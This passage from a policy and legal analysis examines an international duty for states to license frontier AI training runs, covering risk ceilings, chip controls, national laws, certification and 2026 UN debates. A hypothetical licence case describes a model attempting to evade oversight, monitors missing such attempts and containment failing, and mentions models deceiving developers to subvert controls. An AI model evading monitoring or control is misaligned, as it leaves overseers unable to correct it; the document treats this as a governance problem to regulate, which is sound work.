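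Deadlines for reporting incidents vary. Illinois gives developers 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while Anthropic proposes 15 days. A short deadline would not have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until days after the intrusion had ended. Clause 4 therefore makes monitoring a separate duty. The duty to report also depends on how an incident is defined. Anthropic's list includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it might not have counted unless it involved such deception.

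The 1540 pattern fits clause 5 best, because chips are physical goods that states can count, guard and stop at a border. Trager and colleagues would license data centres with more than, say, 1,000 high-end chips. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report frontier training runs. These reports would help expose a developer that split a run among several providers to keep each part below the threshold. Belfield describes a further check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

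The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Belfield reports that many steps involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. Model weights are much harder to control than chips, because a thief can copy them like any other file and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

Reports under clause 6 would have to be more informative than those under Resolution 1540, so that State B could judge whether State A had applied the ceiling. But a full safety case could reveal how a company trains its models. Trager and colleagues would leave the assessment to the home government, so that an international body never needs to see most of these secrets. If a common standard depends on secret knowledge, a state could recommend the standard without explaining the technical reasons for it. They concede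 that such a recommendation would probably be less persuasive to other states.

### How much risk a licence may allow

Suppose States A, B and C each host ten licensed runs a year and set their own ceilings. State A accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanent loss of control per run, State B accepts 1 in 10,000 and State C accepts 1 in 1,000. If every run sits at its ceiling, the combined risk is very nearly the sum:

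10/100,000 + 10/10,000 + 10/1,000 = 1.11% a year.

State C accounts for about 90% of that total. If State A banned frontier training, the total would fall only to 1.10%, so its citizens would lose the industry and remain almost as exposed as before. Developers would also have a reason to move to State C. If all thirty runs took place there, the risk would be about 3% a year and 26% over ten years, assuming the runs are independent.

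National ceilings would also give State B few grounds for complaint against State C. State C could have a licensing law, competent inspectors and a perfect enforcement record, and still permit most of the world's risk. State B might argue that such a high ceiling fails the due diligence standard, but it would have to persuade a court after the licences were already in force.

A common ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per run would lower the total risk from thirty runs to 0.3% a year, but 300 runs under the same ceiling would bring it back to 3%. Negotiators who wanted to limit the overall risk would have to cap the number of runs or tighten the ceiling as the number grew.

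Nobody can measure these probabilities well. Nuclear regulators use such figures, and the American one works with a goal of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, but they have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. The Council on Foreign Relations finds no settled science of assessing frontier AI. Evaluation methods also differ between countries, and Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* notes that they are advancing faster than the formal standards that would make their results comparable, so two honest regulators could apply the same ceiling to the same model and disagree.

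An international text would probably have to express the ceiling as required safeguards and test results, and update them often. Policy proposals have covered such requirements in less detail than legal authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation is far more specific about overriding state laws than about the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on.

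### A licence application with numbers

All figures in this example are invented. The common ceiling is 1 in 10,000. The company in State A wants to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. Its 300,000 chips each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, so the run will take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The company notifies the national authority and submits its safety case. The authority confirms that the company needs a licence.

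In its safety case, the company multiplies three estimates. It puts the chance that the finished model tries to evade oversight at 1 in 20, the chance that monitoring misses such an attempt at 1 in 100, and the chance that the sealed network then fails to hold the model at 1 in 20. For simplicity, everyone assumes that nobody could recover a model that got past both safeguards.

| | Company's safety case | Authority's assessment | Revised application | Second checkpoint |
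|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tries to evade oversight | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Network then fails to contain it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Overall risk | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Decision | Submitted | Refused | Licensed | Suspended |

After 60 days the authority refuses the licence. Its testers managed to hide attempts from the monitoring system far more often than the company had claimed. They also argue that a model able to fool the monitor would be better than average at breaking out of the network, so the company was wrong to rely on a containment figure for ordinary models. The company adds a second monitoring system and removes the network's outside connections. The authority accepts the revised case and grants a licence with checkpoints after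 every 10^27 operations, at about days 39 and 77.

The first checkpoint goes well. At the second, the partly trained model tries to evade oversight in 20 of 100 tests, compared with the 5 predicted in the safety case. The estimated risk is now twice the ceiling. The authority suspends the licence. The company has to stop the training run within 24 hours, and the data centres may no longer supply computing power for it. State A tells the other parties within a week.

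The suspension has to cover more than the training run, because the company already has a model trained with 2 × 10^27 operations. It could use the model internally, or copy the weights to a subsidiary in State C and finish the training there. Clause 2 covers internal use. Clause 5 does not stop the transfer if State C has an equivalent law, but the common ceiling would oblige State C to refuse the run too. If State C set its own ceiling at 1 in 1,000, the company could lawfully finish the training there.

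The authority would also face financial pressure, because 300,000 idle chips would cost $14.4 million a day at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. The company would point out that 20 attempts in 100 tests is a noisy result, and officials who feared its lawyers or the loss of a national champion could find reasons to accept a more favourable estimate. State B would see the decision and its stated reasons in State A's report, but it could not repeat the tests.

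### What existing laws already require

Several jurisdictions have enacted parts of this system. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with a bill, SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine says uses the same template as the other two states' laws.

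| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Heavier duties for large firms | No revenue test | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Notice of a large training run | Yes, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it | No | No | No |
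| Published safety plan | No, but providers must assess and reduce risks | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Approval before training | No | No | No | No |
| Power to order a model off the market on safety grounds | Yes | No | No | No |

None of these laws amounts to a licence, because they all let developers start a run without permission. The American laws mainly require disclosure. The stated aim of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more transparency. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because the state makes companies publish information but does not decide which models are acceptable. Fines in New York and Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation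 and $3 million for later ones, which is less than the cost of six hours of idle chips in the example above.

The EU comes closer, because the Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the rules apply to models that a provider places on the European market, so a company that trained a model in California and used it only in its own offices there would fall outside them.

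Existing state laws would save a licensing authority a good deal of work. California already makes large developers write down how they assess catastrophic risk. New York will require this from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 1 January 2028. All three laws define catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's or user's control. The Illinois plans must also cover risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A licensing authority could use the same documents and add the power to refuse a license. The state laws already contain a partial government exemption, because they leave out lawful activity of the federal government, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out.

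The US federal government does not require AI developers to hold a licence, but it has shown that it can halt access to a model. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

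That is faster than clause 3 requires, but export controls are the wrong power for this purpose. They restrict who may have access to a model, and would not have stopped Anthropic from training it further or letting American staff run it. The government was also worried about misuse in cyberattacks, and Anthropic had no published standard to consult in advance on what it had to show. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. Congress could write a more predictable power into law, but Axios judged in June that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

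### Jurisdictional certification

If national authorities do the licensing, other states need some way to tell good regulators from bad ones. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions by checking whether each had adopted the international standards in its law and could reliably enforce them. The state's own regulator would deal with the companies.

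International bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering already monitor whether jurisdictions adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The Financial Action Task Force, which covers money laundering, assesses countries against eleven outcomes and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar test of results for AI. This would show more than the 1540 figures, which only record who has reported.

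Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Participating states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each state chooses whether to impose the restrictions, from a strong one, in which a state must write them into its law to be certified. Under most agreements, somebody has to organise punishment for a violator, and every state would prefer to leave that to others. In the strong version, the restrictions would apply automatically unless states organised to prevent them.

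The strong version is also more fragile. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others could follow, or the system could be reduced to the basic version. The import ban would also be hard to administer, because it is much harder for a customs officer to establish which model helped design a washing machine than to ask for an aircraft's papers.

Small states could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies for them, which would spare them the cost of building an expert agency. States with leading developers would keep inspections under their own regulators, which would appeal to them because foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn how the best models work. Other states would then have to accept a government's word about its own companies, including those it badly wants to succeed. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy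 Agency, who compared inspections to lift inspections and doubted that a certificate signed by the building's owner would have "the same credibility". Certification would reduce this problem by testing the regulator, but the IAIO would not normally retest the model.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They give three reasons for this limit. Private companies led the field, with about $47 billion of private investment in the United States in 2022 compared with roughly $3 billion from the federal government. Civilian regulation looked feasible, while arms control is slow and often fails. They also hoped that civilian rules would provide methods, and perhaps an informal standard, for military AI later. They still call regulating military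 AI urgent and want work on it to proceed in parallel.

Belfield (2024) developed a version of the idea that relies more on chips. An international agency would harmonise and monitor domestic licensing regimes, and states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. This restriction is easier to enforce than a ban on products because there are few chip suppliers. The proposal depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous numbers of the newest chips. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less useful if algorithms improved enough or developers could spread training over many small sites.

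Nobody has created an IAIO, but parts of the method now exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governance capacity on criteria that include mutual recognition of certificates and market-access arrangements for foreign AI services. Illinois law comes even closer to the method. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must designate federal rules at least substantially equivalent to its own, so that developers can comply with those instead. Illinois would be certifying another government's regime, although only within one country and without any trade penalty.

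### Routes to adoption

A Security Council resolution would be the fastest route if the votes existed. It could bind every UN member at once, as Resolution 1540 did in 2004, but it would need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, from September 2026, finds that the permanent members lack the consensus even to create a dedicated body or agenda item on AI. The Council would also have to decide that private AI development threatens international peace, and the Center says there is only underdeveloped thinking on how AI fits that test. The permanent members may also find these duties harder to accept than those in Resolution 1540, which were aimed chiefly at terrorists and smugglers, because the United States and China would be voting to restrain their own leading companies.

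The Council is also poorly suited to setting a risk ceiling. Some states objected in 2004 that it was legislating, even though the text was loosely worded. They would object more strongly to a fixed numerical limit backed by a power to halt training.

A treaty could contain that detail, because its members would have agreed to it. But it would take years, and in the United States a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Negotiators would also have to decide which states must join before the treaty takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and some still have not. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China could stall in the same way. If it did not require both, it might take effect without the governments that host most of the runs.

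A group of states could start sooner by making access to its markets conditional on compliance. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players could be enough to begin, and Trager and colleagues argue that the organisation itself would not require a treaty. In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, admit AI products only after mandatory testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The group could draw on existing expertise, since eleven jurisdictions now have AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

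This looks like the most realistic start, but both sides have leverage, because a group that excluded American models would cut its own firms off from tools they rely on. Foreign businesses lost such access when Anthropic switched off its models in June, and HSF Kramer reports that a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued over it. Testing at the point of sale would also miss models that a company keeps for itself. To reach those, the group would have to refuse all of a company's products unless its home government licensed every large training run, including runs for models the company never intends to sell.

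## Whether the duty lowers sovereignty costs, and for which states

The main political argument for a duty to regulate is that governments would accept it more readily than an international inspectorate or a limit on their own programmes. This argument depends on sovereignty cost, which is the authority over its own decisions that a state gives up when it accepts an international commitment. It is low when a government promises one specific act, such as cutting its steel tariff, and higher when an outside body decides what the promise requires. It is often highest when the commitment changes how a government deals with its own citizens and companies. That is a problem for this design, because a licensing duty is almost entirely about how a government deals with its own companies.

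Governments can lower the sovereignty costs of a commitment by making it less binding or less precise, or by giving outside bodies less power over it. Resolution 1540 is binding but vague, and its committee has very little power. The model clauses for AI would keep the binding force and the weak outside body, but replace the resolution's "appropriate effective laws" with a common risk ceiling and deadlines measured in hours. States would therefore give up more authority than they did under the resolution, although both leave enforcement to national agencies.

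For AI, the cost has four parts:

- authority to set rules, which here means deciding how much risk of loss of control a country will accept;
- access for outside inspectors, who might learn military or trade secrets;
- freedom of military and intelligence programmes to train whatever they want;
- the domestic cost of regulating one's own industry, in lost investment, legislative effort and quarrels with powerful companies.

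The domestic burden of regulating AI is only partly a matter of sovereignty, because a government that chose to regulate without an international duty would bear it too. But the duty takes away the option of avoiding that burden by not regulating.

### Why the duty looks cheap

The argument that the duty has low sovereignty costs rests on three premises. States already regulate companies, so the duty would extend what they already do. National agencies would enforce it, so no international body would gain power over any country's industry. And no foreigner would enter a military site, because the duty doesn't cover state programmes.

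Governments have the legal power to regulate companies, and some already use it on AI. China has rules on algorithms and training data and requires clear labels on AI-generated content, as The Indian Express reported. Those rules seem mostly about what the public sees, so China, like the United States, would probably still need new laws to license training runs.

Promising other states to use a power also constrains a government more than simply having that power. A government that licenses by choice can raise its risk ceiling next year, exempt a favoured company or repeal the law after an election. Once it has promised other states a common ceiling, any of those decisions could breach that promise. Alter (2008) draws a related distinction for international courts. She argues that governments compromise their sovereignty by definition when they give a court authority over their own conduct,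 whereas authority over others is more common and less likely to have that effect. The AI duty legally binds the government, although it looks like a rule for others because companies have to obey the licence.

Leaving enforcement to national agencies preserves a good deal more sovereignty, because it keeps companies' secrets from foreign officials and leaves the regulator answerable to a national parliament and courts.

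Without outside checking, every state is shielded from foreign inspection. A rule that keeps Chinese inspectors out of San Francisco also keeps American inspectors out of Hangzhou, where the Chinese developer DeepSeek is based. Each government would have to trust the other's regulator or find another way to check compliance. Pressure to add checks already exists. At the Security Council in September 2026, Amodei asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities, Xinhua reported. If states sign a duty with no outside checking because it limits their sovereignty less, their partners may want to renegotiate it a few years later.

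Some governments may also fear that a small secretariat will gradually gain power over them. Alter finds that courts rarely turn authority over others into authority over the governments that created them. The history of the 1540 Committee suggests that the fear is exaggerated for this kind of body, because a single committee member can block its experts' proposals.

The text of the duty would keep military sites closed to foreigners, but some information about military work could still leak. Suppose a company in State A rents part of a data centre to the defence ministry and uses the rest for its own models. A civilian inspector who counts the busy chips can estimate the size of the military project. If the company also needs a licence for its next commercial model, State A has to report the size of the training run to the other parties. Foreign analysts can then subtract that from the site's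 known capacity to get a rough estimate of the military share, and intelligence services routinely use estimates like this.

The exemption also protects less military freedom than it appears to if the armed forces buy their AI from companies. Those companies can supply only models they may lawfully train, so a government that wants a more capable model has to fund a separate project. Only a state that can build frontier models without its private industry, or is ready to take over that industry, gets the full benefit.

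### Four kinds of state compared

The table shows how each sovereignty cost would change if states adopted a duty to regulate instead of a full treaty, which would apply the same limit to companies and state programmes and send international inspectors to both. Comparing the duty with no agreement would be less useful, because every cost would rise or stay the same.

| Cost | United States | China | Middle power with some AI industry | State with no AI industry |
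|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less authority to set rules | Stays: the common ceiling is the same | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Access for outside inspectors | Falls sharply | Falls sharply | Falls a little | Stays near zero |
| Limits on military and intelligence programmes | Falls, but less where the forces rely on commercial models | Falls sharply | Falls a little | Stays near zero |
| Regulating its own industry | Stays high, and could rise | Stays, probably at a lower level | Stays or rises | Rises |

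The duty would spare the United States international inspections and limits on its military, the two sovereignty costs that usually defeat arms control. The United States would still have to accept the same ceiling on AI development. The duty could even be harder to defend at home than a full treaty, because an American agency would have to refuse licences to American companies and take the blame, whereas under a full treaty it could blame the inspectors.

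The duty would reduce the same two sovereignty costs for China. China's domestic cost is probably lower, since the government has closer control over its companies and less reason to fear legal challenges from them. China would object instead to clause 5 of the model text, which forbids the export of listed chips to states without an equivalent licensing law but does not oblige anyone to sell chips to a state that has one. China could therefore pass an equivalent law and still face every American export control now in force.

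China has already made arguments that would support that complaint. In July 2026 it submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on digital security that rejected technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has also warned a Security Council debate against stretching the concept of national security too far or putting up technological barriers, El Balad's *الصين* reports. China would probably want access to chips in return for signing, and Washington could lose more from that concession than from the rest of the agreement.

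A middle power, such as Canada or South Korea, gets less from the exemption because it probably has little military frontier AI to protect. It would also lose access to safety evidence that it wanted from an agreement. Under a full treaty, Canadians on an international inspection team might see the safety evidence for a model trained in California, whereas under the duty Canada would receive a report with the size of the training run and the regulator's reasons. Losing that access is not a sovereignty cost, but a government deciding whether to sign would consider it alongside sovereignty costs.

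Such countries already have little authority over the AI they use. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told an audience in India that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology without first trying to become self-sufficient, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Four months later, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic cut foreign customers off from two of its advanced models. The duty would not stop Washington from doing that again, because it requires controls on developers but does not guarantee anyone access to their models.

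Some middle powers also want to become frontier developers. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intends to take part in the AI race, and that every region should develop its own computing power and language models (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A licensing threshold that no French company reaches today wouldn't constrain France now, but could constrain it heavily in five years. Macron also wants the capacity to audit models instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". A licensing agency would need the same capacity, so France already plans to spend part of the money the duty would require.

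For a state with no AI industry, the duty is a heavier burden than a full treaty. Under a full treaty, international inspectors would have nobody to visit there. Under the duty, the state must pass a law, find people who can assess a safety case and file reports, all for training runs that nobody is likely to start. Trager and colleagues' proposal would reduce this burden by letting the state ask an international organisation to do the monitoring. Refusing to join would also burden the state, because under clause 5 it could no longer import listed chips.

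States with no AI industry may still benefit from the duty. They currently have no say over how much risk companies in California or Hangzhou take, although a permanent loss of control would harm them as much as anyone. If they give up the freedom to host unlicensed training in return for a common ceiling on everyone else's, they gain more influence over their own safety than they lose. But if each host state sets its own ceiling, they take on the paperwork and get almost nothing for it.

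### What governments said in September 2026

AI was mentioned in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called there for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). None of the governments discussed below proposed an international duty to license it.

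Speaking for the United States, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future. He said that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans, and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Taken alone, that sentence describes national regulation much like what the duty would produce. But he also said that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause development, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

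Russia came close to the American position. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador said that the first task was to keep AI's functions under human control, that states should decide on such controls nationally, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. This position is compatible with national licensing but hard to reconcile with a common ceiling, because a state that decides its own controls also decides how strict they are.

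Fu Cong sounded more favourable to regulation. He said technology companies, "especially tech giants", should submit to regulation by law and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He mentioned misinformation and hate speech in the same passage, so he may not have had training limits in mind. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Xi Jinping said at the White House, the day after the Council met, that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

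China's July position paper calls for a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risk of large models, but it also claims a right for every country to choose its own path of AI development, which suggests that China's support may have limits. Two governments could use the same standard to measure how dangerous a model is, and each could still decide to allow it. On military AI, etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports that Fu asked states to be prudent, avoid an arms race and keep the final decision in human hands. Restraint in how armed forces develop and use AI is much less than a limit on what they may train, so the state exemption would suit Beijing as well as Washington.

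Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, made the most direct case for regulating companies. He said governments "cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government". He called for rigorous testing of frontier models and for governments to be able to see what the companies are doing, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain wants to work towards a single set of global principles and standards. This goes further than Kratsios would, because a common standard limits each government's choice, but Miliband did not propose making the standards binding.

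The most detailed government proposal came on 21 September, two days before the Council meeting, when some twenty states and the European Union declared that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* lists Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) reports 20 states, while The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports 21. The counts may differ because the declaration was open for others to join.

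The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. As enikos.gr's *AI* notes, they did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. National governments could impose these requirements by law, so they fit a duty to regulate quite well. The signatories also go beyond that duty by asking states to consider an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Stubb, one of the declaration's organisers, personally prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wants to leave the institution's form open so that nobody rejects it just because it is a UN body.

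The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign. Mesazhi adds that Washington and Beijing have both rejected calls to slow development for safety. Support for firm international rules is therefore strongest among states with few frontier developers to restrain. These states would give up little by accepting a limit on private companies, but they cannot impose one on the states that host those companies.

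### What Washington objects to

The American position could rest on an objection to international control, to binding rules for American companies, or to both. The duty to regulate would greatly reduce international control, but it would still require binding rules.

Much of what Trump and Kratsios said in September was about international control. They attacked a "globalist scheme" and a global regulator, and neither phrase describes an American agency that licenses American companies under an American statute. If international control were their only objection, the text might overcome it by omitting an international inspectorate and describing the duty as cooperation between sovereign regulators.

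The administration's domestic policy suggests that this would not be enough. Congress could pass a federal licensing law without any foreign involvement, and a government that objected only to foreign control could ask for one. Trump instead told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and Kratsios told the Council that he favours "permissionless innovation", which conflicts with a licensing requirement whether the regulator is foreign or domestic.

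On 29 September, a week after that speech, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence, the administration's preferred word for AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All three would be useful in a licensing system. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would be embarrassed but not penalized. The White House evidently accepted some of the substance of regulation on the condition that it was unenforceable.

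But the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic shows that Washington will sometimes direct its AI companies, at least when it sees a security problem.

The June order is weaker evidence that Washington would accept a duty. The government chose the moment, the models and the date on which the restriction ended, and it owed no other state an explanation. The order was also meant to keep a powerful capability away from foreigners, which protects an American advantage, whereas a loss-of-control limit would restrain that advantage. Together, the order and the accord suggest that the administration mainly wants the freedom to intervene hard in one case and leave the next one alone. A duty with a common ceiling would take that freedom away, because an official who wanted to let a promising run continue above the ceiling would have to break a commitment to other states.

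Negotiators could restore the discretion by letting each state set its own ceiling, and the United States might then sign. But in the earlier three-state example, the state with the loosest ceiling produced about 90% of the total risk, so the version easiest for the United States to accept could leave most of the risk in place.

A later administration might see this differently, and some of the pressure on the current one comes from the industry. Xinhua reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. Amodei has asked for a federal agency that can block models. Politicians have less reason to fear a fight with companies that request binding rules, although those companies may still oppose a particular ceiling.

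### When companies are the national advantage

The strategic objection rests on more than one administration's preferences. If a country's lead in AI comes from its companies, limiting them would do much of the same strategic damage as limiting its own programmes. Trump's account of the contest supports this. He told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States leads China "by a lot", a lead that American companies built.

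According to Trager and colleagues, private money made up about 94% of American AI investment in 2022. If capability follows spending even loosely, a full treaty would restrain all American capability and the duty would restrain most of it. The state exemption would therefore protect only a small part of the American advantage. These figures are old and cover all AI, not just frontier models. The private share of frontier training could well be higher today, though counting classified spending would lower it by an unknown amount.

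How much of a lead the limit would destroy depends on its form. Suppose the largest run in State A uses 6 × 10^27 operations, the largest in State B uses 5 × 10^26, and both double every year. Without a limit, the ratio stays at 12 to 1. A hard cap at 10^27 cuts it to 2 to 1 immediately, and to 1 to 1 a year later, when State B reaches the cap. State B gives up nothing during that year. A leader will therefore see a cap as a transfer to its rival, even though the text treats both states equally.

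A required safety case burdens the leader less. State A's companies may keep training larger models as long as they can show that the models will stay under control, and companies with more money and experience may be better at showing this. A 60-day review would still use up about a third of a six-month lead if State B's regulator approved everything overnight, but the lead would survive if both regulators took 60 days. How much of its lead State A loses therefore depends heavily on how honestly State B enforces the rule, and the duty gives State A little means of checking.

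Strict rules in one country can also send its own companies to foreign suppliers, which a government worried about national advantage wants to avoid. The Indian Express reported that Clément Delangue, who heads the American company Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Those restrictions are mostly about misuse, however, and a licence for training would be a different kind of rule.

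The best reply is that no company falls behind by obeying a limit that binds every host state. Companies say they cannot slow down alone because competitors would overtake them, and governments say much the same about each other. The European Union uses this reasoning in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement published by its diplomatic service (EEAS), when it calls for cooperation to avoid a "race to the bottom". Bengio told the Council that the race is "not a law of nature" and results from choices the companies have made. A lead that ended in permanent loss of control would also be worth nothing to the country that held it.

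That reply would be stronger if the rule also covered states' own projects. Under the duty to regulate, State A's companies would stop at the limit while State B's defence ministry could go past it, so State A's government could not be sure that complying would leave it no worse off. It might still sign, because the exemption for state projects would also let it move its most important private project into a state programme and keep its advantage without breaking its promise.

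## Where private development ends and state development begins

How the text separates private from state development determines whether State A could move its best private project into a state programme without breaking its promise. The boundary is already blurred, because AI companies sell to armed forces, government laboratories run company models and some governments own developers. Negotiators could borrow a test from existing international law or write a new one based on a project's ownership, purpose, funding or location.

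### What existing law offers

A government can cheaply meet the "lawful authority" test in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, because an official's signature may be enough.

The main alternative comes from the law on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct, which the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out in its Articles on State Responsibility. A UN compilation of decisions shows that courts and arbitrators often apply the Articles as customary law, although the Articles are not a treaty.

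Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, which include ministries, armed forces, courts, provinces and mayors. This applies whether the organ is governing or doing business, so a defence ministry that trained a chatbot and sold it to the public would be running a state project.

Article 5 also attributes to the state the conduct of bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are using that authority. The Commission's commentary mentions private prison guards and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it polices its trains, but not when it sells tickets or buys carriages. An AI company with a legal power to decide visa applications might therefore act for the state when it ran its model on them, but probably not when it trained its next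 model, since that is more like buying carriages.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in a 1986 case about the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The Court held that heavy subsidies and dependence were not enough to make the United States responsible for the contras' violations of the law. The United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which those violations occurred. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, deciding a different question, used a looser standard called overall control, which requires the state to have a role in planning and supervising operations as well as providing money and equipment.

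Suppose a defence ministry pays for a training run, supplies the chips and sits on the steering committee. It would probably have overall control of the project but might not have effective control of the run. A treaty that borrowed Article 8 would have to specify which of these two standards applies, or each government could pick whichever suited it.

These rules fit the AI exemption badly because the incentives are reversed. The Commission wanted to stop governments from escaping responsibility by disowning the people who act for them, whereas a government that wants to avoid a duty to regulate would claim a company's project as its own. Article 4 offers little protection against that. A state cannot disown a body that really acts as its organ, but if the state's own law calls the body an organ, "no difficulty will arise", according to the commentary. A parliament could make a company's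 training division part of the defence ministry on paper and leave the staff, chips and managers where they were.

Article 11 would be even more convenient for State A. Under it, private conduct becomes the state's own to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it. Such an admission is normally against a state's interest, but here State A could respond to the discovery of an unlicensed run by announcing that it had been a government project all along.

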